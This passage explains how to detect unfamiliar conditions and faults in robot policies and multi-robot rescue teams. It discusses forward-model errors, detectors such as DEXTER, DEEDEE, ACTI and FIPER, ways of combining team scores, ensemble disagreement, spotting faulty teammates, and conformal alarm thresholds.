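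Delayed observations are hard for both kinds of check to catch because, as Mittag and colleagues point out in their description of the benchmark, a reading from several steps ago is still a normal reading. A forward model can detect the mismatch with the latest command, but it often fails to.

Forward models can also miss unfamiliar conditions. If robot A enters a vast empty hall unlike any training map, its moves may still work exactly as predicted, though an observation check would probably raise an alarm. When smoke makes a blocked cell look empty, the observation check fails, and the forward model can reveal the problem only after the robot drives into the rubble and stops. Neither check would help with the misplaced coin in CoinRun if coins had appeared in many different places during training but the agent had still learned to go right, because the screen would look familiar and every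 jump would work as predicted.

### Small faults that persist

A loose track might leave robot A 0.2 meters short on every move. The usual error is 0.3 meters, so no single shortfall stands out. But after 20 moves the shortfalls add up to 4 meters, while independent errors centered on zero would typically add up to about 1.3 meters. A detector that checks each move separately misses this buildup.

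Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that earlier tests hid this weakness. Those tests mostly added fresh random noise at every step or changed something constant, such as gravity. Real faults often last: dust on a lens distorts one image after another in the same way. The researchers therefore trained policies with noise already present and, partway through each test run, made the noise depend on its own past without changing its strength:

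$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

$Y_t$ is the noise at step $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ is its new random part, and $\phi$ sets how much of the previous value carries over. A second version used the value from two steps earlier. A detector could no longer succeed just by registering that noise had appeared.

In 18 tests with noise on the observations, PEDM had an average AUROC of 0.59. The researchers' own detector, DEXTER, averaged 0.83. DEXTER takes the last ten readings from each sensor, calculates hundreds of statistics, such as the number of peaks and how strongly each reading resembles earlier ones, and passes them to an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. Unusual cases tend to end up alone after fewer splits, so they get higher scores. DEXTER+C also adds up the scores over time (cumulative sums). PEDM remained slow in most tests even when its scores were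 added up in the same way, possibly because squaring the error removes its direction.

On the older tests, however, DEXTER was worse than PEDM at detecting severe changes. Nasvytis and colleagues used five such changes to Cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. PEDM had an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 and, with cumulative sums, raised the alarm within three steps on average. DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.71 and needed at least 50 steps. But DEXTER did better than PEDM on four of the five minor versions of these changes. The researchers suggest using both, which makes sense for a robot that may both fall suddenly and wear down slowly.

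Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) asked in *DEEDEE* whether a detector needs hundreds of statistics. Their method keeps two for each sensor: the mean of the last ten readings and the similarity between the latest reading and the earlier ones. The similarity is proportional to $\exp(-d/\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the sum of squared differences and $\sigma$ is a width the designers tune.

Averaged over 24 tests with correlated noise, DEEDEE had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for DEXTER and 0.60 for PEDM. It trained in about 2 seconds, while PEDM took 4 minutes and DEXTER took 20 minutes. The paper says DEEDEE beat PEDM in every one of these tests, but its table shows PEDM ahead, 0.87 to 0.82, when a simulated arm had strong noise that depended on the previous step. PEDM also scored at least 0.95 on four of five severe changes to the same arm, where DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72.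 So the two statistics can replace most of DEXTER's features but not PEDM's forward model.

DEEDEE can miss a slipping robot because it does not consider which way the robot was commanded to drive. On a normal drive north toward the wall, four distance readings might be 6.0, 4.5, 3.0 and 1.5 meters. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, their similarity is 0.04. Readings of 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.5 on wet debris have a similarity of 0.70, so the difference is easy to measure. But if A drives east alongside the wall, the distance to the north does not change and the similarity is 1. Training contains many such drives, so a high similarity is a sign of trouble only if the detector also has the command to drive north.

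### Forwards and backwards

Mittag and colleagues also tested how much the action contributes and whether a second model that runs in the opposite direction helps. Their method, ACTI, has a forward model and a backward model. The backward model takes the next state and the action and predicts the state before them. The score starts from the difference between two log probabilities:

$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

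Here $q_f$ and $q_r$ are the probability densities under the forward and backward models. On rough ground, motion is hard to predict in either direction, so subtracting one from the other should cancel the shared difficulty. ACTI then measures how many standard deviations $i_t$ is from its normal value at that step of a run and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

The researchers ran fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks with ten policies each. The main comparison used four faults: noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in all readings and a stuck actuator. With the stuck actuator, the detectors received the command but not the action the robot carried out, as would often happen on a real robot.

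| Detector | Average AUROC | Average delay (steps) | Median time per step (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 12.5 | 222 |
| Single forward model | 0.911 | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 46.4 | 18,439 |
| Disagreement among forward models | 0.864 | 27.1 | 2.9 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 30.7 | 0.6 |

ACTI ranked first, but its backward model was not the reason. In a control comparison, a version with only the forward model raised alarms about two steps sooner, and its AUROC did not differ significantly from the full version's. The researchers recommend the forward-only version.

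Much of the improvement came from processing the errors better. For faults of medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and added four steps of delay. Comparing each score with the normal value for that step raised the AUROC by 0.009 and cut the delay by 16 steps. Including the action raised it by only 0.010 and cut the delay by about six steps. The policies mostly took the same action in the same state, so the state already indicated the likely action. Including the action might help more with a robot that samples its actions from the policy's probabilities.

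Comparing each step's error with a normal value for that step would be harder in a rescue. Simulated runs of one task follow a similar course, but 300 seconds into a mission, robot A could be in a corridor one time and on a rubble pile the next. Engineers could instead group normal errors by terrain or speed. Averaging errors over time would be easier to apply in a rescue. A few extra seconds of slipping before detection would not matter much in most places, but could be serious near a stairwell.

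### Both signals or either

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER, a method that raises an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the planned actions are also uncertain. It requires both conditions because many unfamiliar observations are harmless. FIPER is designed for policies that generate a short sequence of actions from camera images.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity by applying random network distillation to the policy's internal features. It measures action uncertainty by drawing a batch of action sequences, sorting the planned positions at each future step into bins and calculating the entropy. If five of ten samples go to −1 and five to +1, as they might when two routes are equally good, the entropy is 0.69 nats and the variance is 1. If the ten samples instead spread evenly from −0.9 to 0.9, each in its own bin, entropy rises to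 2.30 nats while variance drops to 0.33. Judged by variance, the clear choice between two routes would be the more uncertain case. FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window, so one odd image does not trigger an alarm.

The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two with real robots, which folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair. They used only successful runs, 50 per simulated task and ten per real task, to train the novelty detector and set the thresholds. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failed runs that raised an alarm and the share of successful runs that didn't. FIPER's accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for its entropy score alone, 0.67 for its novelty score alone and 0.69 for the best earlier method. Combining the two scores hardly improved on entropy alone in the simulated tasks. Most of the gain came from the chair task, where each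 score alone had an accuracy of 0.80 and the two together had 0.96.

Whether the rule required both signals or accepted either one had a larger effect. The researchers tried each rule with a constant threshold and one that varied during the run. Alarm times are expressed as a share of the maximum run length.

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs with an alarm | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
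| Both | Varying | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Either | Varying | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Both | Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

Raising an alarm when either signal crossed a constant threshold caught about as many failures as requiring both to cross a varying threshold, and caught them earlier. But it also raised alarms in 57 percent of successful runs, compared with 35 percent when both signals were required. Even 35 percent would be a lot for one operator with three robots.

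Requiring two signals to agree before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more failures than acting on either one. If two independent signals each detect 80 percent of failures and each give a false alarm in 5 percent of normal runs, an alarm that requires both will detect 64 percent of failures and give false alarms in 0.25 percent of normal runs. An alarm that requires only one will detect 96 percent of failures but give false alarms in almost 10 percent of normal runs. Real signals are rarely independent, and requiring both works best when real failures trigger both and harmless events usually trigger only one.

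Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, found that raising an alarm when either of two signals indicates failure can also work well. They trained one network to recognize failure from the current image and another to predict how the situation would look to the first network after the planned action. The second network can warn before the robot moves, whereas a forward-model error can only be measured afterwards, but the training needs examples of failed runs. In simulated tasks with the OpenVLA policy, a score that rewards both accuracy and early warning was 0.67 for the first network, 0.68 for the second and 0.70 for an alarm from either. When Liu and colleagues retested FIPER on that policy, its accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.72 for random network distillation alone. But FIPER's first alarm came later, on average 81 percent of the way through failed runs, compared with 60 percent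 for random network distillation, counting missed failures as 100 percent.

Neither of FIPER's rules is likely to help the slipping robot, because its observations are familiar and its policy is certain. The forward-model error should therefore be able to raise an alarm on its own. In ordinary corridors, where harmless novelty is common, an alarm from FIPER's rules could still require both unfamiliar observations and high entropy. Near a drop, either should be enough, because a policy that is wrongly certain in smoke would trigger only the novelty signal, and the team could lose a robot while waiting for entropy to rise.

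### What the extra model costs

Measuring action entropy takes no extra computation for robot A, but policies like the ones that FIPER monitors must first generate a batch of action sequences.

A small forward model adds very little computing. At the speed in the detector comparison, it would score all 3,600 moves of the three-robot mission in about 2 milliseconds, while PEDM would take 0.8 seconds and DEXTER over a minute. A robot's computer may be slower, but a forward model would still take a tiny fraction of each second. PEDM's small advantage in AUROC over the single forward model hardly justifies about 350 times the computing, at least for those four faults.

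Collecting the data takes more work. Mittag and colleagues used 30 normal runs per policy to train each detector, 20 to measure normal scores at each step and 20 to set the threshold. For a rescue robot, at least some of these runs should take place on real ground. If the simulator's track friction is slightly wrong, a forward model trained only in simulation will have a high prediction error on every real move. The engineers would also need new recordings after fitting different tracks or a heavier sensor, even if the policy stayed the same.

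Camera images add another difficulty, because much of the next image may be unrelated to whether the robot moved correctly. Robot A could avoid this by predicting only its position and a few range readings. One small forward model per robot is therefore worth adding to the entropy score, which takes no extra computation. The model's errors also take little data to send by radio, so A could warn B about the wet debris before B reaches it.

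## Combine the estimates of several robots

A's warning about wet debris helps B only if the team has a rule for weighing it against the other robots' scores, and that rule has to account for how the robots affect one another. If A slips and stops in a corridor, B senses a stationary robot where training nearly always had a moving one. B's score may then rise, and can even be the highest in the team, although nothing is wrong with B. A also draws its moves at random, so B could not predict them exactly even in familiar conditions.

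No robot senses the whole block, so some problems show up only when the robots compare readings. Suppose robot A senses robot B two cells to its east, while B senses A two cells to its east. Each reading is ordinary by itself, but they can't both be right.

### What researchers have measured in teams

No published study appears to have trained a rescue team, recorded each robot's action entropy and ensemble disagreement, then introduced smoke or silenced a robot and recorded both measures again. Jayalath, Morad and Prorok (2024) came closest in *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication*, where they checked whether a team's combined observations were unfamiliar. Their simulated agents share what they observe, and a single autoencoder learns to reconstruct the whole set. For a search task in which two agents must stand near a target to discover it, they trained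 the autoencoder on random samples from teams of one, two and three agents. They set the alarm threshold at the average training error plus three standard deviations.

The error rose above the threshold with teams of four and five agents, and also in a cooking game when one agent received only random noise. These are drastic changes, and the paper reports average errors during training, not false-alarm rates on missions. The alarm for larger teams would also have been partly unnecessary, because policies trained with four or five agents and the same autoencoder still scored clearly higher than policies without communication. The agents could always receive one another's messages, but A and B may not be able to after minute 14.

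*Coordinated Autonomous Drones for Human-Centered Fire Evacuation in Partially Observable Urban Environments* (2025) varied a simulated evacuee's starting point and destination. The further these points could lie from those in training, the less often the rescuers reached the evacuee, though they still succeeded in over 40 percent of runs when both points could be anywhere on the grid. The published rescue rate does not show whether the policies became less certain as they failed more often.

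*Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a kind of confidence in its agents' estimates of which class of task they are facing. On unfamiliar tasks, the agents predicted the closest class from training, sometimes with high confidence. This may help them choose sensible actions, as the paper suggests, but it would make their confidence a poor warning that a task is unfamiliar.

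Tests on single agents and image classifiers provided the evidence that a finished policy's entropy detects novelty poorly, that ensembles do somewhat better than one network, and that forward models catch altered movements. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the CoinRun study and similar work on detectors did not address teams. The formulas still apply to each robot, since each has an ordinary policy network. The AUROCs may not hold for teams, because teammates make even normal observations more varied.

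### Mean, maximum or sum

Suppose the engineers have put the three robots' scores on a common scale, on which each robot normally scores about 0.2.

| Scores of A, B and C | Mean | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 0.45, 0.45, no report | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, only the maximum detects C's problem in the first row. But the mean should have a lower threshold than the maximum, because averaging reduces random variation. If each robot's normal score has a standard deviation of 0.1 and varies independently, the mean of three scores has a standard deviation of 0.058. A threshold three standard deviations above normal is then 0.37 for the mean and 0.5 for a single robot. With these thresholds, both rules detect the problem in the first row, but only the mean detects the one in the second,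 where all three robots are slightly worse than usual.

The mean's weakness grows with team size. In a team of ten with one robot at 0.9 and nine at 0.2, the maximum is still 0.9, but the mean is 0.27, which is below its three-standard-deviation threshold of 0.295.

The sum is the mean multiplied by the number of robots that report, so it ranks situations in the same order as the mean as long as every robot reports. When C drops out in the third row, the sum falls by a third and no longer triggers an alarm at a threshold of 1.2, so the loss of a robot would look like an improvement.

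A fourth option is to count alarms. Kazari and colleagues describe one rule that acts when any robot raises an alarm and another that waits for a minimum number. Suppose each robot detects smoke 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of clear moments, independently of the others. The chance of a team alarm is then:

| Situation | Any robot | At least two robots |
|---|---|---|
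| Clear air everywhere | 3.0% | 0.03% |
| Only C in smoke | 80% | 1.6% |
| All three in smoke | 99% | 90% |

Waiting for two robots to have high scores before raising an alarm works well for changes that affect the whole team but is almost useless for a fault in one robot. A rescue team needs to catch both, so the alarm should use the highest score in the team instead. The software should also show which robots have high scores, since that helps the operator guess the cause.

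### Entropies add, and alarms coincide

For action entropy, the sum has an exact meaning. Each robot draws its own move, so once everyone's observations are fixed, the probability of a joint move is a product:

$$\pi(a_A, a_B, a_C \mid o_A, o_B, o_C) = \pi_A(a_A \mid o_A)\,\pi_B(a_B \mid o_B)\,\pi_C(a_C \mid o_C)$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging each term over the joint moves leaves that robot's own entropy:

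$$H(\pi) = H(\pi_A) + H(\pi_B) + H(\pi_C)$$

If robots A and B are in clear corridors with an entropy of 0.29 nats each and C is among rubble with 1.28, the team's joint entropy is 1.86 nats. That is 45 percent of the maximum for 64 joint moves (4.16 nats), the same as the average of the robots' own percentages (21, 21 and 92). Joint entropy therefore hides one uncertain robot just as the mean does.

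The sum would be too high if the robots coordinated their random choices. Suppose A and B use a shared random number to decide which goes left and which goes right. Each robot's move has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but there are only two possible joint moves, so the joint entropy is also 0.69 nats, not the sum of 1.39.

Alarms can be correlated even when the draws are independent, because one cause can change all the observations together. Suppose smoke fills the block 10 percent of the time, and the detection and false-alarm rates are the same as before. Each robot's alarm is then on 8.9 percent of the time. If the alarms were independent, all three would be on together 0.07 percent of the time. They are actually on together 5.1 percent of the time, about 70 times as often, and nearly always in smoke. Three simultaneous alarms are good evidence of a shared cause, so the operator should not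 treat them as three separate emergencies.

Robots can also all fail to raise an alarm for the same reason. If A, B and C run copies of the same network, they share its blind spots, so three low scores are little more reassuring than one.

### Teams that learned different conventions

An ensemble of separately trained teams can disagree even in familiar conditions. Suppose engineers train the team four times. In two of the runs, A learns to search the west side of the block while B takes the east, and in the other two they learn the reverse. Both divisions of labor earn the same reward. At the entrance, two of A's policies go west with probability 1 and the other two go east with probability 1, so the entropy decomposition attributes 0.69 nats to epistemic uncertainty, even though the entrance is the one place that every training mission included.

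This is worse than a single robot's choice between two equally good routes, because whether A's choice is good depends on B's. If A follows a policy from the first run and B follows one from a run with the opposite convention, both go west and leave the east unsearched. With three robots and three sectors, there are six possible assignments. If each is equally likely, two training runs give A the same sector one time in three. This argument is based on the symmetry of the task, not on an experiment, and a layout that clearly favors one assignment would reduce the problem.

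Small networks that imitate the deployed policies avoid this problem because they all copy the same convention. An alternative that takes more computation is to keep the deployed policies of B and C fixed and train several versions of A alongside them. If B always goes east, training encourages every version of A to go west, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to reflect missing knowledge.

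Training the ensemble in a single run should also help, since its members learn from the same team's experience. Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent several value networks trained this way. In tests, each agent takes the action that most of its networks rate highest, so one network's error is less likely to disrupt the team's coordination.

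### Chance that looks like ignorance

Teammates' random moves can inflate an ensemble's disagreement even when everyone follows the same convention. Schäfer and colleagues give the example of a heavy object that two agents have to lift together. While its partner is still trying random actions, an agent that attempts the lift sometimes succeeds and sometimes gets nothing. Networks trained on different samples of these attempts therefore estimate the value of lifting differently. During training, Schäfer and colleagues steer agents toward actions with high disagreement, because these often need coordination. The disagreement fades once the agents reliably succeed together.

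Danino and Shimkin (2025), in *Ensemble-MIX*, show how this can mislead a learning team. In their simplest test, one taxi carries a passenger to a handoff point and a second taxi completes the trip. Both must cross a busy road, and they receive a random penalty whenever they are on it together. The penalty averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 11, while a successful handoff or delivery earns 10. As training went on, the variance of each taxi's ensemble concentrated on the road instead of at the handoff point and destination, where the taxis still had something to learn. The variance on the road increased with the number of taxis.

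A short calculation shows why more training may not remove it. Many algorithms move a value estimate a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward each new reward. For rewards with variance $\sigma^2$, the estimate never settles, and its long-run variance is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,\sigma^2$$

With an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.1 and the road's variance of 128, the variance of each estimate is 6.7, which is a standard deviation of 2.6. The estimates of ensemble members that learn from different crossings will keep differing by about that much, even when there is nothing left to learn.

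Danino and Shimkin also measured the effect in a game where agents surround prey. When they made all the agents choose more randomly, the variance of the critics' estimates rose by 44 percent. They propose kurtosis as a replacement, which rose by only 3.9 percent:

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j (Q_j - \bar Q)^4}{\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_j (Q_j - \bar Q)^2\right]^2}$$

Here $Q_j$ is the estimate from critic $j$ and $\bar Q$ is the average of all $N$ estimates. Kurtosis is high when a few critics are far from the rest. If nine critics estimate 0 and one estimates 1, the kurtosis is 8.1. If five estimate 0 and five estimate 1, it is 1, the lowest possible value, although the variance is nearly three times as large as in the first example.

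Kurtosis worked well as a guide for exploration. On three combat maps and a driving task, the full method scored between 0.82 and 0.96. With variance in place of kurtosis, it scored between 0.69 and 0.82, slightly worse on every task than with no such guidance. But the comparison of 44 and 3.9 percent exaggerates the advantage, because each change was about three times its combined margin of error. Kurtosis would also be a doubtful choice for an alarm, because if smoke doubled all the differences between the critics, their variance would quadruple but kurtosis would stay the same.

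All these measurements come from training. The critics no longer change during a mission, but their disagreements from training remain. Even on a normal day, Robot A's critics might therefore disagree most at narrow doorways where robots often got in each other's way during training. The engineers should measure normal disagreement at these doorways separately before they choose a threshold.

### Send the prediction error itself

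A robot can send its teammates a compressed description of what was unexpected, instead of a single score. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with two robots in a simulated warehouse. The robots carry requested shelves to a delivery point and then return them. Each robot senses only the three-by-three block of tiles around it, and three obstacles change position every 1,000 steps.

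Each robot has a forward model that also uses the other robot's message. At every step, an autoencoder compresses the model's prediction errors into five numbers. Because these errors may be irrelevant to the task, the robot adds five bits that it has learned to choose by trial and error. The other robot's policy receives all ten values as part of its next input.

Lee and colleagues trained the robots for 10 million steps, changed the warehouse and retrained them briefly. In one version, they added delivery points, which should make the work easier. In the other, harder version, they moved the shelves toward the walls, where other shelves blocked them. The table shows the average number of deliveries per run.

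| Messages | Training conditions | Extra delivery points | Shelves near the walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.16 | 2.04 | 1.34 |
| Learned bits only | 2.12 | 2.04 | 1.33 |
| Encoded prediction errors only | 2.21 | 2.04 | 1.25 |
| Both | 2.51 | 2.29 | 1.45 |

The combined messages raised deliveries by 12 percent with extra delivery points and by 8 percent with the shelves near the walls. Prediction errors alone did not raise deliveries under either change. The combination also raised deliveries by 16 percent in the training conditions, so the robots may simply have learned a better policy that stayed better after the change. The robots with combined messages also trained with an entropy bonus five times as large as the others', and the extra exploration could account for some of the difference.

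The experiment measures how well the robots adapted, not how good their uncertainty estimates were. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the messages distinguished changed warehouses from normal ones, and they leave interpreting the messages to future work. A rescue team that does not retrain on site would gain less from the messages, and an operator could not read them. A plain message giving the cell, the size of the error and the time would be more useful for A's warning about wet debris.

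Lee and colleagues contrast their approach with that of a 2021 paper by Abu, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which introduced messages about "confusion". Confusion depended on the reward at a single step, so it was sensitive to random rewards and did not account for long-term consequences. It would not work on a rescue mission, where the robots receive no reward.

### Lost messages

Radio links often fail after disasters, and *Decentralized Uncertainty-Aware Active Search* (2024) cites Hurricane Katrina as an example. Suppose C's last score before it fell silent in minute 14 was 0.2. It is safer for A to store the time of each score and mark C as unknown after, for instance, ten seconds without a new one than to keep using 0.2 indefinitely. A should certainly not replace the missing score with zero. A's own score may also rise simply because C is silent.

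Partial communication failures leave the robots with different information about the team. If C's score of 0.9 reaches A but not B, A will raise an alarm and B will carry on. A can fix this by passing on the scores it has received. The maximum is convenient because duplicates do not affect it. If B later receives the same 0.9 from C, the maximum is still 0.9, but a sum would count the score twice unless every message carried its sender and time.

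### A teammate that is wrongly confident

None of these rules helps if C reports a score of 0.05 when it should be 0.9. This can happen without a saboteur like the one in *AdverSAR*, since a policy that is wrongly certain in smoke will report low entropy. The other robots then need evidence other than C's report, and the best available is C's behavior.

Kazari and colleagues train a network on each observing agent to predict a teammate's next action from the observer's own observations. For a robot that sets its speed and turning rate, the network predicts a Gaussian distribution. The score compares the probability density $f$ of the actual action with the highest density anywhere:

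$$z = \log\frac{f(a)}{\max_x f(x)}$$

With $d$ commands and accurate predictions, $z$ averages $-d/2$ and has a variance of $d/2$, whatever the situation. So for two commands, both the mean and the standard deviation are fixed: −1 and 1. The detector adds up deviations over time. For scores that are too low, it computes

$$c_t = \max\left(0,\; c_{t-1} + \frac{-d/2 - z_t}{\sqrt{d/2}} - w\right)$$

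where $w$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. A second total covers scores that are too high, which can happen if a teammate behaves too regularly.

For example, A might predict that C will drive at 1 meter per second, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and go straight, with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians per second. If C drives at 0.6 meters per second and turns at 0.3 radians per second, the errors are two standard deviations in speed and one in turning, and $z$ is −2.5. A healthy robot would score that low about 8 percent of the time. But if C keeps moving this way, the total grows by 1 each second with $w = 0.5$, so a threshold of 5 triggers an alarm in the sixth second.

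The 2025 detector follows an earlier one for discrete moves, which Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) describe in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The same score works for the search robots' four moves. If A gives C's moves probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, either of the two least likely moves scores $\log(0.05/0.70)$, or −2.6. With discrete moves, the normal average depends on the predicted probabilities, so the software has to recalculate it at every step.

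Kazari and colleagues tested the Gaussian version in four simulated team tasks by taking over one agent. The AUROC was above 0.99 in every task when the attacker was trained to do as much damage as possible. It ranged from 0.88 to 0.99 for attackers that knew about the detector and tried to evade it, from 0.68 to nearly 1 for random actions, and from 0.58 to 0.88 for small harmful changes to normal actions.

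The paper concludes that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection, but its reward figures partly contradict this. In the World Comm task, random actions cut the team's reward from 37.6 to 30.4, about two thirds of the drop caused by the worst attack, yet the AUROC for detecting them was only 0.68. This weak result matters for a rescue team because a broken robot probably behaves more like one taking random actions than like a trained attacker.

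Each agent in the study also had at least one teammate that could follow its actions at all times, but A and B can sense C only within four cells, or two in smoke. If A is in smoke itself, its predictions about C may be wrong because A's observations are unfamiliar.

A robot can escape detection if the software averages its scores over the whole mission. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) describes a hostile robot that the detector first flagged and then cleared after a series of normal actions raised its average. Suppose 10 odd moves score −3 each, and then 50 normal moves score −0.5 each. The average rises from −3 to −0.92, which would clear the robot if the threshold were −1. The team could prevent this by keeping an alarm active until a person or a separate check clears it.

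Ranking the robots by suspicion does not solve the problem either. *BARD-MARL* (2026) tests a detector on networks of traffic signals, including cases in which compromised signals report inverted queue lengths. In the controlled experiments, the detector received the true share of compromised signals and flagged that share, starting from the top of its ranking. A rescue team doesn't know how many of its robots are faulty, and a ranking of A, B and C always puts one of them first, even when all three are healthy.

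Robots can also compare observations and vote on whether one of them is faulty. Bossens, Ramchurn and Tarapore (2022), in *Resilient robot teams*, review methods in which each robot checks whether its teammates are experiencing the same change and treats the change as a possible fault if they are not. They warn that local conditions such as low friction can look like a fault. If robot A slips on wet debris while robots B and C are on dry ground, the vote would go two to one against A, even though its tracks are fine. Before excluding A, the team could test whether it still slips on dry ground or, if the debris is otherwise safe, whether B slips in the same spot.

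## Set the level at which an alarm is raised

Someone has to choose the alarm threshold no matter how the robots combine their scores, because the formula for a score does not include one. An ensemble disagreement of 0.5 may be high in one environment and low in another (Upadhyay, 2026). Upadhyay's *UNIQ* trains controllers from recorded data and uses disagreement to decide how cautiously they should learn. Without the step that rescales disagreement for each environment, the result on one simulated task fell from 59.3 to 16.1, though this was a single training run.

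### Collect familiar missions

Engineers can interpret a score by comparing it with scores from missions in familiar conditions. For robots A, B and C, familiar conditions are clear air, stable rubble and three working radios. These missions should also last the full 20 minutes. If the engineers set the threshold using ten-minute missions, the scores would have about twice as many chances to cross it during a real mission.

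These missions must be new to the trained models. Suppose robot A's forward model has errors of up to 0.6 meters on the missions it was trained on and up to 0.9 meters on new missions in the same conditions. A threshold of 0.7 meters would raise no alarms on the old missions but would raise false alarms on the new ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports that detectors flagged successful runs as failures when their thresholds were set from the demonstrations used to train the policy. Agia instead used new successful runs, 50 per simulated task, and left out badly executed ones.

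The team therefore needs separate missions for training the policy, training any extra model behind the score, and setting the threshold. The proof behind FIPER, the detector that combines unfamiliar observations with action entropy, requires this separation, but its designers used the same runs to train the extra model and set the threshold. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports that this worked well, but suggests that separate runs might bring the false-alarm rate closer to its target.

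### One percent, 3,600 times

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the team's 3,600 decisions per mission would produce about 36 false alarms, and a mission with none would be practically impossible. If the scores were independent, keeping 95 percent of missions free of false alarms would require a rate of about one in 70,000 decisions. The team would have to record about 20 familiar missions to expect even one score high enough to raise an alarm at that rate.

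Waiting for three high scores in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if the scores were independent. With independent scores, the chance of three in a row at any given step would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the team would have a false alarm about once in 280 missions. However, a robot in an awkward doorway now will probably still be there a second later. Suppose a high score is followed by another 80 percent of the time. The 36 high scores then come in about seven streaks with an average length of five, and 64 percent of the streaks last at least three seconds. That makes between four and five false alarms per mission, over 1,000 times as many as with independent scores. Waiting for ten in a row would still leave about one per mission, and every real alarm would come nine seconds after the first high score.

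### A threshold for the whole mission

Conformal prediction avoids the problem by treating each mission as a single case. The engineers run 99 familiar missions and record the highest score any of the three robots reached in each. They use the 95th smallest of these 99 scores as the threshold. At most 5 percent of comparable missions will then have a false alarm.

The proof only needs a ranking. If a new mission is comparable to the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all 100 missions. It can exceed the threshold only by taking one of the top five places, and the chance of that is 5 in 100. It doesn't matter how the scores within a mission depend on one another or what shape their distribution has. For $M$ familiar missions and a limit of $\delta$ on the share of missions with a false alarm, the threshold is the highest score with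 rank

$$r = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

counted from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For $M = 99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 95.

A small set of missions cannot support a strict limit on false alarms. A limit of 5 percent needs at least 19 missions, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score. Ten missions cannot support a limit below 9.1 percent, because a new mission has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten. Skipping the "+1" in the formula matters most for small sets. With ten missions and a limit of 10 percent, the full formula sets the threshold at the highest score, while the shortcut sets it at the second highest and allows false alarms in 18 percent of missions. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses an uncorrected threshold of this kind and therefore describes its error level as approximate.

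The 5 percent is also an average over the sets of familiar missions that the engineers might have collected. With any one set of 99 missions, the true rate will typically be within about 2 percentage points of 5 percent. With 19 missions, the typical deviation is almost 5 points.

The limit covers the whole team because the engineers took the highest score among all three robots. If they set a separate 5 percent limit for each robot, up to 15 percent of missions could have a false alarm. False alarms can also add up if action entropy and the forward-model error can each raise an alarm alone. Setting each of their limits at 2.5 percent keeps the total within 5 percent, but requires at least 39 familiar missions.

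### What makes missions comparable

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the missions, including the new one, would have been equally probable in any other order. Whole missions can meet this assumption if they start independently under the same conditions, but single seconds do not, because a robot's situation in second 301 depends on its situation in second 300.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) use one number per run for this reason in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*. They warn that hardware wear, sensor drift, and changes in the environment or in operators' behavior can all break the assumption. A rescue robot that has driven through rubble for a month is no longer in quite the same condition as it was during the familiar missions.

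A simulator can produce 99 missions quickly, but real missions are not exchangeable with simulated ones if the robot's tracks grip differently in simulation. Driving 99 real missions would take 33 hours, which is a lot of work for a small team but feasible. Driving 19 would take a little over six hours.

A conformal threshold limits false alarms in familiar conditions but does not guarantee that the robot will detect a change in conditions. If the robot's uncertainty scores were random numbers, the threshold would still keep false alarms to 5 percent of familiar missions, but it would also raise an alarm in only about 5 percent of missions with smoke. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), which introduced an earlier detector for robot policies, adds that the method may also raise an alarm when a policy succeeds in unfamiliar conditions.

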